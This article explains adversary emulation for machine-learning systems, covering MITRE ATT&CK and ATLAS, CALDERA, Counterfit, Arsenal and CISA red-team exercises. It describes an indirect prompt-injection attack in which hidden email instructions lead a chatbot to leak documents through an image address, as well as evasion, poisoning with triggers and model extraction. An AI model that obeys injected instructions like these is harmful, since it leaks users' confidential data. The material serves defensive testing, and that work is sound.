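# Adversary emulation for machine-learning systems: replaying known attacks to test defences

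## What adversary emulation is and how it differs from penetration testing

Adversary emulation tests computer defences by replaying attacks that real attackers have already used. A team carries out each attack step by step, without doing real damage, and records how the defences respond. The method was developed for ordinary office networks. In the early 2020s, security teams also began applying it to machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from training data. These systems include image classifiers, malware detectors, chatbots, and agents that read files and use tools on someone's behalf.

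Suppose a company runs a chatbot for its staff that can read an employee's email, search internal documents and answer questions about both. The company hires a penetration tester for two weeks and lets her try anything within agreed limits. She gets the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, attacks the web page around it, guesses at document addresses, and then finds a forgotten administrator account with a weak password. Her report ranks the account first among six weaknesses, and the company closes the account.

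A month later, an emulation team tests the same chatbot, starting from a published account of an attack on a similar assistant. In that attack, an intruder sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee asked for a summary of the inbox, the assistant read the email, followed the instructions, collected confidential text and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the text to the intruder's server. The emulation team repeats the attack with a test account, invented secrets and its own server. The mail filter lets the email through, and the chatbot follows the instructions. The chatbot's log shows the document search but omits the email that triggered it. The browser refuses to load an image from an unknown server, so the text never leaves the company, but nobody gets an alert.

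The penetration tester found ways in that the company had not known about. The emulation team showed the company how it would fare against one known attack: what its defences blocked, what they logged, whether anyone got an alert and whether anyone acted on it. Only a single browser setting kept the intruder from the documents, and the staff would never have heard of the attempt. The emulation team would have missed the forgotten administrator account because it was not looking for one.

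### Tactics, techniques, procedures and what a defender can see

Practitioners describe an attack at three levels of detail: tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting a first foothold or stealing data. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, and a procedure is the exact set of steps used in one case. In the chatbot attack, stealing data is a tactic and smuggling text out in an image address is a technique. The procedure includes everything particular to that incident, such as the wording of the email, the search the assistant ran and the server that received the data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the abbreviation more loosely in its *Cyber Incident Exercising Technical Standard* (2023), for the patterns of activity or methods that analysts associate with a particular attacker.

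The levels matter because an emulation team can only run procedures, while a defender wants to recognise techniques. If the company filters for the exact wording of the test email, it will pass the same test next month, but an attacker who rewrites two sentences will still get through.

Telemetry is the record that a system keeps of its own activity, such as prompts, tool calls, file reads and network traffic. Detection happens when a rule, a monitor or a human analyst recognises attack behaviour in that record. The two can fail separately. The chatbot's log lacked the email, so no rule could have connected the document search to its cause. Even with a complete log, the company would still have needed a rule to raise an alert and a person with the time and authority to act on it.

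### Five kinds of test

A vulnerability scan, the simplest kind of security test, uses software to check machines against a database of known flaws, usually without exploiting any. In a penetration test, a human leads the work within an agreed scope and deadline. The client gets a risk-ranked report of confirmed weaknesses with advice on fixing them, according to Security Boulevard's *Penetration testing vs red teaming* (2025). In a red-team exercise, the testers pursue an objective, such as reaching the payroll system, by any route a capable attacker might choose. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises for organisations that ask, and its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* explains that the team simulates real malicious operations to assess detection and response. Breach and attack simulation products run a stock of attack procedures automatically, often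 every day.

| Method | Source of the attack | Goal | Freedom of the tester | Who knows of it | Output | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Database of known flaws | Find unpatched or badly configured software | Almost none | IT and security staff | List of flaws by severity | High |
| Penetration test | The tester's skill and curiosity | Find exploitable weaknesses | Wide, within scope and deadline | The system's owners, often the defenders too | Risk-ranked report with fixes | Low: another tester takes another route |
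| Red-team exercise | An objective, plus the team's idea of a capable attacker | Test prevention, detection and response together | Very wide | Usually a few trusted contacts | Account of the intrusion and of the defenders' response | Low |
| Adversary emulation | Documented behaviour of real attackers | Learn whether defences block, record and report that behaviour | Narrow: target details may change, the behaviour may not | Varies; defenders often take part | Result for each step: blocked, logged, alerted, acted on | High, if the team keeps its procedures and set-up |
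| Breach and attack simulation | A vendor's stock of automated procedures | Check that defences still work | Choice of procedures and schedule | Security staff | Pass or fail for each procedure, over time | Very high |

Repeatability is the most useful column for anyone who has just fixed something. Andrew Costis of AttackIQ, a company that sells this sort of testing, says in *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026) that teams must repeat the attack behaviour after a repair to check that the repair worked. He is right, because a second penetration test by someone with different habits may never touch the repaired part. Even an exact repeat is less conclusive with chatbots, since a language model can respond differently to the same email on a second run.

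Practitioners use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. IBM's team of hired hackers, X-Force Red, did not expect the industry to agree on testing terms soon, so it defined its own. *Enhance your penetration testing regime* (2024), from the British standards body BSI, treats red-team schemes such as the Bank of England's CBEST as a way to extend penetration testing, while others keep the two separate. *Adversary simulation*, the NCSC's guidance for prospective buyers, uses "adversary simulation" and "red teaming" to mean the same thing.

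The term "emulation" is itself used inconsistently. In early 2023 CISA's red team attacked a US federal agency under a programme named SILENTSHIELD. CISA described the opening phase as a no-notice, long-term simulation of a hostile state's operations, which is a red-team exercise by the table above, but Nadeau (2024) reports that CISA called that phase "adversary emulation". AI developers use the vocabulary even more loosely. When they say that they red-teamed a model, they often mean that people or programs tried to provoke bad answers from it, with no defender involved. A buyer can clear up most of this confusion by asking which recorded attack the testers intend to reproduce. If they have no particular attack in mind, they are not offering emulation in the narrow sense.

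### From a spreadsheet to a library

The narrow sense of adversary emulation came out of a 2013 experiment at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE put sensors on desktop computers at its site in Fort Meade, Maryland, and set attackers (a red team) against defenders (a blue team). ATT&CK's project leader described the experiment in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. Observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real intruders and asked it to adjust, but they had no shared language for saying how. So they built the exercise around attack scenarios from honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do to them. Along the way they listed intrusion techniques in an Excel spreadsheet.

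The spreadsheet became ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour against computer networks and devices. Trellix's *What Is the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* describes a table in which each column is a tactic and each cell is a technique that serves that tactic, with documented cases of its use. MITRE's emulation team used the catalogue to plan its exercises, and the detection team used it to check its progress. According to MITRE's *ATT&CK 101*, detection improved quickly and in a way that the researchers could measure and repeat, and they released the catalogue to the public in May 2015. That edition had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. By the time D3 Security published *See the Evolution of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework from 2015 to Now*, the catalogue had grown to 14 tactics, 188 techniques and 379 sub-techniques.

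MITRE fills the catalogue mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and updates it twice a year. It also adds new techniques from published research when they closely resemble what attackers commonly do. Relying on reported attacks makes emulation realistic but also delays it, because somebody has to suffer an attack, notice it, and publish enough detail before anyone else can replay it.

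MITRE (2017) described how to use the catalogue for testing. Defenders pick a behaviour, work out which sensors would record it, write a rule to recognise it, have an emulation team carry it out, and refine the rule. In the same year, MITRE published an emulation plan for APT3, analysts' name for a hacking group they link to China. An emulation plan, or playbook, is an ordered set of procedures, with set-up and clean-up, that reproduces a documented attack. The APT3 plan ran in phases, from the initial compromise through spreading across the network to carrying data out. It was based on public reporting, which is incomplete for any group because victims seldom publish every command an intruder typed. Whoever writes a plan therefore has to make informed guesses about some steps.

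A full plan takes a skilled team days to run. Also in 2017, the security company Red Canary released Atomic Red Team, an open collection of very small tests, each tied to one ATT&CK technique. One test covers scheduled tasks, the Windows feature that starts a program at a set time. Attackers use it to restart their software after a reboot. The test is a short text file that contains the operating system it suits, a note that it needs no administrator rights, and default settings for the program to start (the harmless Windows command prompt) and the time (8:10 p.m.). The file also contains one command to create the task and another to delete it.

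The tester runs the creating command on a machine with the company's usual protections and asks the following questions in order:

1. Did the protective software stop the command?
2. If the command ran, did Windows record it? Windows can write a security event for every new scheduled task, but only if an administrator has switched on that kind of auditing, and many discover during the test that nobody has.
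3. Did the record reach the system where analysts look for trouble, and did a rule there raise an alert?
4. Did anyone respond?

Finally, the tester runs the command that deletes the task and checks that the task is gone. The exercise takes minutes, but a detection rule can pass it and still work badly. Legitimate software creates scheduled tasks constantly, so a rule that fires on every new task will pass the test but flood analysts with false alarms. A rule that looks for the command will also pass, but it will miss an attacker who creates the same task through a programming interface.

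Real intrusions are sequences of actions, and MITRE's CALDERA, an open-source emulation platform, can run such sequences as well as isolated tests. The operator runs a central server and installs a small program, the agent, on each test machine. CALDERA defines each procedure as an "ability", labelled with its ATT&CK technique. An ability has a version of the command for each operating system and usually a clean-up command. An "adversary profile" is an ordered list of abilities. CALDERA can store values from one ability's output as "facts", which the next ability can use as input.

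A profile named Thief, from CALDERA's standard collection, shows how this works. One ability creates an empty folder on the test machine, and the server stores the folder's location as a fact. Another searches for files with certain endings and returns their paths, which the server also stores as facts. The command for the copying ability has blanks for a file path and a folder, which the server fills from the stored facts before sending the command to the agent. Another ability compresses the folder and reports the archive's name, and the last uploads the archive to the server. If the search finds no files, CALDERA does not run the copying ability because it has no file path to put in the command. Office workers routinely create folders, copy files and compress them, so only the sequence looks like theft, and a company that has tested its rules one technique at a time may have no rule for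 that sequence.

Since 2020, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does joint research with companies, has collected full emulation plans in its Adversary Emulation Library, starting with one for the criminal group FIN6. Each entry summarises what analysts know about a group and gives the steps to reproduce its behaviour. The steps are written for people to read, and often also in a format that CALDERA can load. MITRE built a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

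### Two exercises and a new scheme in 2026

CISA's advisory "A Tale of Two SOCs", published on 25 August 2026, is an unusually clear public example of why detection needs its own test. A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches for alerts. CISA's red team attacked a government body (Organization A) and a water utility (Organization B) at the same time, using what the agency called similar tradecraft.

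At Organization A, the team found a web application that still had its factory passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the team gained access to four workstations, exploited badly configured defaults to take control of the whole Windows domain, collected passwords stored in readable form, and entered three sensitive business systems and the cloud. The team then read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed. Starks's *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026) reports that the emails contained low- and medium-severity alerts about the intrusion, but the analysts had not responded to them. Thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings, had buried the alerts. Analysts also dismissed one genuine alert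 as a false positive because they could not find out who owned the server. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it.

At Organization B, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Having lost that foothold, CISA switched to an "assume breach" test. Trusted contacts at the utility, who knew of the exercise, ran the team's software on an ordinary machine to give the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. From that machine, the team took over the domain and reached a gateway to the industrial control network. Starks reports that the defenders spotted the team again there and cut the machine off.

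A penetration tester would have given the two organisations rather similar reports. Both kept passwords in readable files, underestimated cloud risks, and had no process for cancelling stolen access tokens. They differed mainly in how they handled alerts. Organization A had telemetry and alerts, but the information on the screen did not reach anyone with authority to act.

Still, this compares only two organisations, and the attacks on them were similar but not identical. The phishing emails at Organization A came from a colleague's domain, which makes both filters and people less suspicious, while the utility's employees received spearphishing emails, which are written for particular targets. That difference may explain some of the gap between "nothing detected" and "two minutes". An emulation team that ran identical procedures at both sites could have separated how good the defenders were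 from how convincing the emails were, though its attack would have been less inventive.

The British agency, the NCSC, deliberately made the opposite choice when it announced its Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme on 11 November 2026. Under the scheme, it vets commercial suppliers who will attack critical organisations on request. The suppliers study a client's technology and exposure, then write an attack plan to suit. Muncaster quotes the agency as saying that testers should not be "constrained by documented tactics, techniques and procedures". By the definitions above, this is red teaming rather than emulation. The choice makes sense because a hostile state that wants to switch off a water supply may not repeat its past attacks. Chapman (2026), in *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*, notes that the agency recommends such tests particularly to large organisations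 with established security controls and monitoring.

That recommendation suggests replaying known attacks before commissioning bespoke ones. A company whose chatbot logs omit the emails the chatbot reads will learn little from an inventive attacker it cannot see. Replaying a few known attacks would expose the gap in the logs sooner and for much less money. The quality of bespoke attacks is another concern, because it depends so much on who carries them out. The NCSC's *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*, a blog post on the scheme's standards, acknowledges that services on the market vary significantly. The agency is starting with a minimal version of the scheme to gauge demand.

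### What there is to emulate against machine learning

ATT&CK's techniques still apply to the servers that run a model. The model adds its own weaknesses, and most documented attacks on machine learning fall into a few classes.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged but alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. Changing a few pixels can change the label a model assigns to an image, and adding some bytes to a malicious file can get it past a malware detector.

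Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips examples into the training data so that the finished model either performs badly or behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears.

In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. Any single query can pass for a customer's, so a defender has to look at the volume and pattern of queries.

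A model supply-chain attack reaches the victim through something the victim downloads, such as a model file, dataset, software library or agent add-on. Some model file formats can run code as the file loads, so the attacker may control the machine before anyone queries the model.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, like the email to the company chatbot. It works because the model receives its instructions and other content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

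These attacks leave different traces from a network intrusion. Standard security products record new processes and network connections, but not necessarily which document a chatbot had just read when it called a tool. An emulation team that replays a prompt injection will often find that the evidence it needs was never recorded.

Attacks on AI systems are also easy to confuse with attacks that use AI. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, describes a series of reports in November 2026 about various groups using AI agents to break into networks. He judged the operations fast and large in scale, but the flaws they found unsophisticated and well understood. The targets were ordinary networks, so a defender can prepare for such attacks by running ATT&CK procedures at higher speed.

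Whether an attack counts as an attack on an AI system depends on what the attacker subverts. For example, an intruder might inject instructions into a company's own agent and have it copy files and open connections inside the network. This is an attack on an AI system because the intruder got in through the company's model, even though everything afterwards looks like a conventional intrusion. An emulation plan for it needs to include both the injected text and the file reads and network traffic that follow.

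## 2018 to 2021: attack toolkits and the first catalogue of attacks on machine learning

By 2020, researchers had published several free code libraries for attacking machine-learning models. The libraries mostly produced adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong. The libraries made these evasion attacks easy to run and compare, but security teams still had no list of attacks that had worked against AI systems in commercial use. Microsoft and MITRE published the first such catalogue in October 2020.

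### Toolkits for adversarial examples

CleverHans, the oldest of the four main libraries, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compares the horse to models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents the library, which gave researchers standard versions of published attacks. Without a standard version, a good test result could mean either that the model is robust or that the tester coded the attack badly, as *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) points out.

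*Foolbox* (2017) introduced a library that measures robustness by the smallest change to an input that fools a model. The tester chooses what counts as fooling it, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), IBM's broader library of the same name works with nine popular machine-learning libraries and includes defences, as well as detectors for evasion and poisoning attacks.

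Attacks on text need different methods because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented a library that builds each attack from four parts. A goal function defines success, and a transformation proposes edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Constraints rule out edits that change too much, and a search method decides which edits to try. The library came with 16 attacks from the research literature.

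### One evasion attack, worked through

Suppose a model gives the correct label y to an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. The attacker wants a small change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible. A function L, the loss, measures how wrong the model is, and a limit ε caps the change to any single number:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

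An attacker with full access to the model can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. The quickest attack takes a single step, raising each number by ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim any total change that exceeds ε.

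For a linear classifier, the single step is the best possible attack. For example, a hypothetical mail filter might compute a score from four features of a message, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and block the message if the score is above zero. The attacker sets ε to 0.1 and moves every feature in the direction that lowers the score.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Contribution | Altered value | Contribution |
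|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Constant | | | −0.10 | | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.18 (blocked) | | −0.08 (delivered) |

The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26. To bring the score to exactly zero, the attacker needs an ε of 0.18 / 2.6, or about 0.07, which is the kind of figure Foolbox reports.

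Images are easier to attack because they contain so many numbers. With 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 1. Changing every pixel by the same amount in random directions typically moves it by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. Researchers value gradients because they show the right direction for each pixel.

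An outside attacker usually cannot see the weights, but can estimate them by experiment if the filter returns its score. Raising feature 1 by 0.1 lifts the score from 0.18 to 0.26, so its weight is 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8. Five queries, one for the original message and one for each feature, recover all four weights. The same method needs 10,001 queries for the image, and a nonlinear model needs a new estimate after every step. Attackers can use fewer queries by trying random changes and keeping those that help. They can also train a copy of the model on its answers and use the copy's gradients to make examples that may also fool the original.

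*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that query-only attacks are less effective against real cloud services than published results suggest. Those results report success rates above 95% from fewer than 1,000 queries, and the paper attributes the inflated figures to several common mistakes. The attacker also has to turn the altered numbers back into something usable, such as a malicious program that still runs. For network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the features are closely correlated and constrained, which leaves little freedom to adjust them one by one.

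None of this was adversary emulation. The calculation above is not based on any particular attacker, so it gives no reason to expect this attack rather than another. It also leaves out the rest of the mail system, including the sender's account, any limit on repeated queries and the person who opens the message. The libraries report how often an attack succeeded and how large a change it needed. A defender also wants to know whether five nearly identical messages would show up in a log, which a test on a model in a researcher's notebook cannot show.

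### How prepared companies were

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, asked 28 organisations how they protected their models. Where possible, they interviewed both the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. Most built their models with standard toolkits, while ten relied on machine learning as an online service.

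Of the 28 organisations interviewed, only three said that they secured their machine-learning systems. Twenty-two did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's summary says that 25 lacked the right tools, apparently counting the three government bodies as unprepared. Five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

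The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning and six chose model theft, but only two chose adversarial examples, which were what the toolkits mainly produced. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. The published answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against such attacks.

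The sample had no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also leaned towards security-sensitive organisations with mature machine-learning projects, so a typical company was probably even less prepared. Later interviews suggest the problem was widespread. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, which found that practitioners had low awareness of security threats because they put functionality first.

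Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended something close to emulation, in which developers would run the attacks that would harm their organisation and check that they could trace the resulting telemetry events back to the attack. Those events should then go to the system that security analysts already monitor. The researchers also asked for a searchable collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK.

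### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, on 22 October 2020, with contributions from 11 other organisations. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* lists IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto among the contributors.

The matrix is laid out like ATT&CK, with seven tactics as columns: reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence, evasion, exfiltration and impact. The project's *advmlthreatmatrix initial release* shows techniques specific to machine learning in orange and those taken from ATT&CK in white. "Persistence", for example, includes both using a malicious model file to maintain an intruder's access and the conventional technique of altering a user account.

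Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the partners copied ATT&CK's form because security analysts already knew it. Dark Reading cites a survey in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK. The form also suited the attacks, since Microsoft had found that attackers combined ordinary methods such as phishing with techniques aimed at models. The company hoped that security teams would carry out similar attacks on their own systems to check their monitoring.

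The first release came with seven case studies:

| Target | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, a face-recognition company | A security researcher | Registered an account on a misconfigured server and reached private code, passwords and stored video |
| GPT-2, OpenAI's language model | Machine-learning researchers | Built a similar model from public descriptions before OpenAI released the full version |
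| Proofpoint's mail filter | Two security researchers | Trained a copy of the filter on scores it left in email headers, then wrote emails that the real filter let through |
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Twitter users | Fed it offensive messages, from which it learned, until Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours |
| An internal Azure service | Microsoft's red team | Found the model file through a valid account, prepared adversarial examples offline and replayed them against the live service |
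| A Microsoft product for running AI on local devices | Microsoft's red team | Altered an image automatically until the product misclassified it |
| A commercial face-identification service | MITRE's red team | Designed a physical patch on a substitute model and used it to make the service misidentify a face |

Of these cases, only the attack on Tay involved hostile outsiders, so the release is generous in describing them as evidence that attacks are happening "in-the-wild". The GPT-2 case is hard to call an attack, and the Clearview case used no machine-learning technique. Unlike ATT&CK, the matrix was not based mainly on reported intrusions. The rules for submitting a case required a commercial system in production but not a real criminal. For emulation, the cases therefore show what can work against a real product but give little indication of what an intruder is likely to try.

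The matrix did not rank the risks or recommend particular defences, because the partners thought the field had not yet agreed on any. By October 2021, MITRE had turned the matrix into ATLAS, which included 15 case studies.

### What a defender would need to repeat the Cylance attack

One case that the project added after the launch shows how far a published attack can be from a usable emulation plan. In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to judge whether a program is malicious. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) records the attack in six steps:

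1. The researchers read Cylance's public talks and patent filings.
2. They obtained the product.
3. They switched on detailed logging, which exposed how the model scored files.
4. They worked out which attributes raised or lowered a file's score, and discovered a second model that could overrule the main one.
5. They added attributes of harmless files to malware by hand.
6. The second model approved the altered files, so the malware passed.

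The harmless attributes were strings of text from a video game, which the researchers appended to the malware without rewriting it. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered malware samples, including all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%.

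A defender who wanted to repeat the attack from MITRE's steps and the CERT note would have some of the necessary details:

| Detail | Published | Missing from MITRE's steps and the CERT note |
|---|---|---|
| Target | CylancePROTECT before 21 July 2019 | Exact product build, model version and settings |
| Added text | Strings that the model associates with harmless files | The strings themselves, how many to add and in what order |
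| Malware | Names of a few families, such as Dridex and Zeus | A list of samples, or a safe substitute for them |
| Success | The product classifies the file as harmless | Whether the malware then ran, and whether another protection stopped it |
| Telemetry | Nothing | What the product, Windows or the network recorded |
| Clean-up | Nothing | How to restore the test machine |

In a September 2019 update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Skylight named the game as *Rocket League* and released the list of strings. By then most of the vulnerable installations were gone, because Cylance had automatically sent a patch to every connected customer from 21 July. A defender who ran the old strings on a patched machine would learn whether the patch stopped them. Cylance considered the flaw fully fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to allow new versions of the attack.

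The missing telemetry matters more than the missing strings. The researchers did nearly all their work on their own copy of the product, so a victim could have observed only the arrival of an altered file, and neither account describes what that looks like in a log. The Proofpoint attack should be easier to notice because, according to MITRE, it involved sending many emails through the filter to collect its scores.

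The CERT Coordination Center advised developers of security products to test their models with CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. This was sensible advice for finding similar weaknesses, but none of those libraries would have reproduced this attack as it happened. In *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, Pearce (2021), one of the two Proofpoint researchers, came closer to the idea of an emulation library by advising testers to collect and store adversarial examples and treat them like TTPs. He also listed Microsoft's new Counterfit, an early attempt to make the research libraries usable by security teams.

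### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Researchers had spent years refining gradient attacks, while the people defending commercial systems seldom worried about them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two groups were responding to different problems. Attackers use simple tactics to get past AI systems, so practitioners have had little reason to prioritise defences against sophisticated attacks.

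The argument grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where several participants from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved adversarial examples. They then examined web pages from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found low-effort tricks that phishers had used for decades.

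They also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block large-scale attempts, including attacks that need many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system does not respond instantly, so a spammer may never learn which change made a difference. The five-query calculation for the invented mail filter would fail here because it needs an immediate and exact score.

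Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

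The early cases mostly support the argument. Neither Skylight's attack nor the three described here needed a gradient. In the clearest criminal case, fraudsters deceived a tax authority's face-recognition system, causing losses of over $77 million according to MITRE (2023). They bought identity details and face photographs, used software to make the photographs blink, and fed the resulting video to the system through a fake camera app. Twitter users corrupted Tay just by talking to it. In another case, someone uploaded altered ransomware files to a malware-sharing platform, and several security companies' systems began to label files as ransomware even when the files could not run. According to the project's later *Case Studies Page*, that person used an existing tool to produce the altered files.

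The cases that involved gradients or similar optimisation came from researchers and red teams. For example, a team that evaded Kaspersky's malware detector trained a substitute model and used its gradients to alter malicious files. The attack shows that the method can work against a commercial product, but not that criminals use it.

Still, the evidence that real attackers do not compute gradients is weaker than the title suggests. The phishing study looked only at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack would make the detector classify a malicious page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients by saying they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks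 on ML-NIDS* still cited their work in 2026 for the absence of any known case in network intrusion.

A model can also be vulnerable when the attacker has no access to its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would run much the same search, but choose the changes at random and keep the best. It makes sense for an emulation team to start with cheap attacks such as the fake camera, because criminals have already used them.

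Gradient attacks become more plausible once an intruder has stolen the model, as Microsoft's red team did in the Azure case. The team computed its adversarial examples offline, where the defenders could not see them. A replay of that case should therefore test whether the defenders notice an ordinary account copying the model file.

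## 2021 to 2023: Counterfit and Arsenal, the first emulation tools for machine learning

In May 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line program that runs published attacks against machine-learning models. In March 2023, Microsoft and MITRE built it into Arsenal, a plugin that adds attacks on AI systems to CALDERA, MITRE's emulation platform. These tools let security staff attack a model without a deep background in machine learning, but the staff still had to work out for themselves whether the defenders had noticed the attack.

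### How Counterfit attacks a model

Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack a single model. Microsoft turned them into a general tool so that its red team could attack many models at once. The team used it to automate techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and replay them against the company's live AI services.

The tester first writes a "target", a short piece of code that loads sample inputs, sends them to the model and returns the answers. Because this code handles the connection, the model can run on a laptop or in somebody else's cloud. The tester then picks an attack that suits the type of data. Microsoft's documentation for *Counterfit* lists 19 attacks for text, 50 for images and 13 for tables of numbers. Most come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, but 31 of the image attacks are simple edits, such as blurring, cropping or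 adding an emoji, which Counterfit takes from Facebook's AugLy library. These edits are closer to the simple tricks real attackers use than gradient-based attacks are.

The documentation's own example attacks a credit-fraud detector with HopSkipJump, an evasion attack that needs only the model's verdicts and not its scores. Suppose the model flags a payment as fraudulent. The attack starts from a different set of numbers that the model accepts, and moves towards the flagged payment until the verdict is about to change. At that point it tries B small random changes, u₁ to u_B, and computes

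direction = (1/B) × (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_Bu_B)

where φᵢ is +1 if the model accepts the payment after change i, and −1 if the model flags it. The average points roughly towards the side where the model accepts payments. The attack takes a step that way, moves back towards the flagged payment, and repeats. It ends with numbers that the model accepts and that differ as little as possible from the original, usually after thousands of queries.

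The result may not correspond to any payment a criminal could make. Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, raised this problem in Microsoft's announcement, calling it vital to understand when changes to a model's input numbers can be made in reality.

Microsoft designed Counterfit to resemble Metasploit, a standard program for exploiting network flaws, so that penetration testers would find the commands familiar. Testers can accept the default settings for an attack, choose random ones or set their own. They can run the same attacks on many models and repeat them after a repair. Counterfit logs its attacks on the target, and Microsoft suggested that these logs would help developers understand how their models fail. The logs do not show which attacks the tested company's own monitoring detected.

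Microsoft suggested vulnerability scanning as one use for Counterfit, and that term describes the tool better than "emulation" does. Its attacks come from research papers and image-editing software, while emulation starts from what a particular attacker did. Counterfit could supply one step of a replay, such as the adversarial examples in the Azure case, but the tester would need other tools to log in through a valid account and copy the model file.

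### What Arsenal added

Arsenal combined Counterfit with those other steps. MITRE (2023) announced it on 2 March 2023, saying that security practitioners could use it to emulate attacks accurately without a deep background in AI. Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE Labs, said that other automated tools were better suited to research on weaknesses inside a model than to the threats a model faces as part of a company's network.

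MITRE ATLAS's *Arsenal* documents ten abilities, the individual procedures that CALDERA can run:

| Stage | Number of abilities | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding services | 5 | List a machine's network interfaces and addresses, list the programs waiting for connections, scan other machines, and find servers that run TorchServe |
| Finding and staging model files | 3 | Find saved TensorFlow models, copy them to a folder for removal, and find images and run a classifier on them |
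| Gaining access to a served model | 1 | Find the address where TorchServe accepts inputs for the model |
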